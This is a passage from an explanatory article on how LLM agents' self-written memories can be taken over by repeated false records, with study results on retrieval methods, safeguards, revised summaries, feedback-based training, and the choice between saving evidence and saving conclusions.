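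Following the majority is sensible for a model that knows nothing else, so the false majority at the start explains part of this result. The mistake is to treat the model's own repetitions as new evidence. A memory that starts with nine false records and one true one can end with 159 false and one true, without any new observations.

Majority-following can't explain every case. Chen and colleagues also started one of the models with only one false record in ten, and false records still took over in half of its 20 runs. They have not established why the runs split this way.

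Takeover also depends on how the agent retrieves its records. In a test that started with one false record in ten, ranking the records by similarity to the question lowered the takeover rate from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false at the start, the same method led to a takeover every time. The method kept returning the same records, so the memory tended to stay mostly true or mostly false, as it had started.

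The models repeated false records less often when they knew the fact well, but they still often did so. When the questions were about real capital cities and every retrieved record was false, the models repeated a false answer 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

Chen and colleagues also tested three safeguards:

- **Adding true records.** Fifteen true records added at the start reduced takeovers from 47% to 20%. The same number spread through the run reduced them to 33%, and at the end to 40%. The order was the same in a larger test with 220 runs per schedule. One record counts for more among ten than among 150.
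- **Checking consistency.** A rule that saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority made matters worse when most records were false, because it admitted the false value and rejected corrections.
- **Marking the source.** Labels showing where a record came from helped only if they were related to whether the record was true.

Because early records have so much influence, the order of tasks may determine what an agent ends up believing. Nakayashiki cites direct evidence from Ye and colleagues (2026), who reran two memory-based self-improvement methods with the tasks shuffled. The results varied a good deal between runs and depended on task order, and the evaluator's mistakes produced false memories.

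### Learning from true outcomes

Memory can improve judgments considerably when it includes what happened. In *LLM-as-RNN*, Lu, Tamo and colleagues (2026) had a model keep a short written summary and revise it after every prediction, using the true answer or, in another version, a critique by a model. They instructed the model to correct mistaken beliefs in the summary instead of just adding to it.

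The tasks were to predict a patient's main diagnosis at the next hospital visit, the next day's weather, and the closing price of a stock index. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses for three of the ten models tested.

| What the model could read | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest visit only | 28.0% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Full history | 35.0% | 41.3% | 44.8% |
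| A summary of each visit, never revised | 43.4% | 46.2% | 49.7% |
| One summary, revised after each prediction | 55.2% | 58.0% | 64.3% |

The gains were smaller for weather and share prices. Gemma 3 27B, for example, predicted the weather equally well with revised and unrevised summaries. Lu and colleagues report especially large gains on long sequences, as one would expect if the model learns from its errors. But the revised summary differed from the others in two ways: the model could correct old beliefs, and it received explicit feedback on its predictions. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

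Feedback can also help an agent evaluate attempts that nobody else has checked. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), an assistant completes a task and receives one score with a written comment. The feedback came from a model that simulated a user and had a hidden list of requirements, so the results show what such feedback could do, but the study didn't test how well real users would provide it.

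After each task, the assistant made seven more attempts in a copy of the user's files. An unchanged copy of the original model used the feedback on the first attempt to write grading criteria, then scored the new attempts. Tan and colleagues used these scores to train the assistant, so it stored what it learned in its weights rather than in notes.

With Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, the average score on new research tasks rose from 21.3 to 41.2. Training only on the attempts the user had scored raised it to 37.0. On office tasks, the average rose from 40.2 to 46.8, or to 44.5 with training only on the scored attempts. The model did worse on research tasks when the grading criteria were based only on the task description, which suggests that the user's feedback made it a better judge of its own work.

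The model's scores were still too generous overall, but this did less harm than in a self-graded memory because the training compares attempts at the same task with each other. If the model adds 20 points to all seven attempts, their order and the gaps between them stay the same. But when a memory saves every answer above a fixed grade, 20 extra points can turn a rejected answer into a trusted example.

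Two methods that kept the weights fixed and relied on saved examples or skills did worse in the same tests. The method based on written skills lowered scores during deployment by 1.1 points on research tasks and 6.5 points on office tasks. Stored guidance sometimes didn't fit the task, and these small models often failed to read or carry out the skills they had saved.

### Saving evidence or saving conclusions

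After failing to sell a lamp on Monday, an agent can save the evidence ("Offered at £60 on Monday, no buyer") or a conclusion ("£60 is too much for a lamp"). A later session can weigh the evidence against nine earlier sales at £60. A session with only the conclusion has no record that it rests on a single day, and so no basis for deciding how much weight to give it.

An agent can also easily count the same conclusion more than once. Suppose it estimates that a keyboard is worth £40 and saves the estimate, then reads it and saves the same figure again on each of the next four days. It now has five notes that all come from one judgment. If a keyboard then sells for £60, averaging all six figures gives £43.33, while averaging the one judgment with the one sale gives £50. To avoid this, the agent needs to record which figures are its own estimates and which are sale prices, and count each judgment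 and each sale only once.

Several models in *Lessons from Luck* followed a lesson that conflicted with the log, so having the evidence available isn't always enough. The study also didn't test a plain record of the failure, so the case for saving evidence is partly indirect. The indirect support is that checking memories against outside facts has produced gains, and that an agent's repeated answers can crowd out a true record.

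Evidence takes more space to store than conclusions, and an agent can't reread every sale before pricing each lamp. A running count such as "ten lamps offered at £60, nine sold" is nearly as short as a lesson and summarizes the evidence without giving one quiet Monday too much weight. The count alone would hide a real fall in demand, however, so the agent should also keep the dates and results of the most recent sales.
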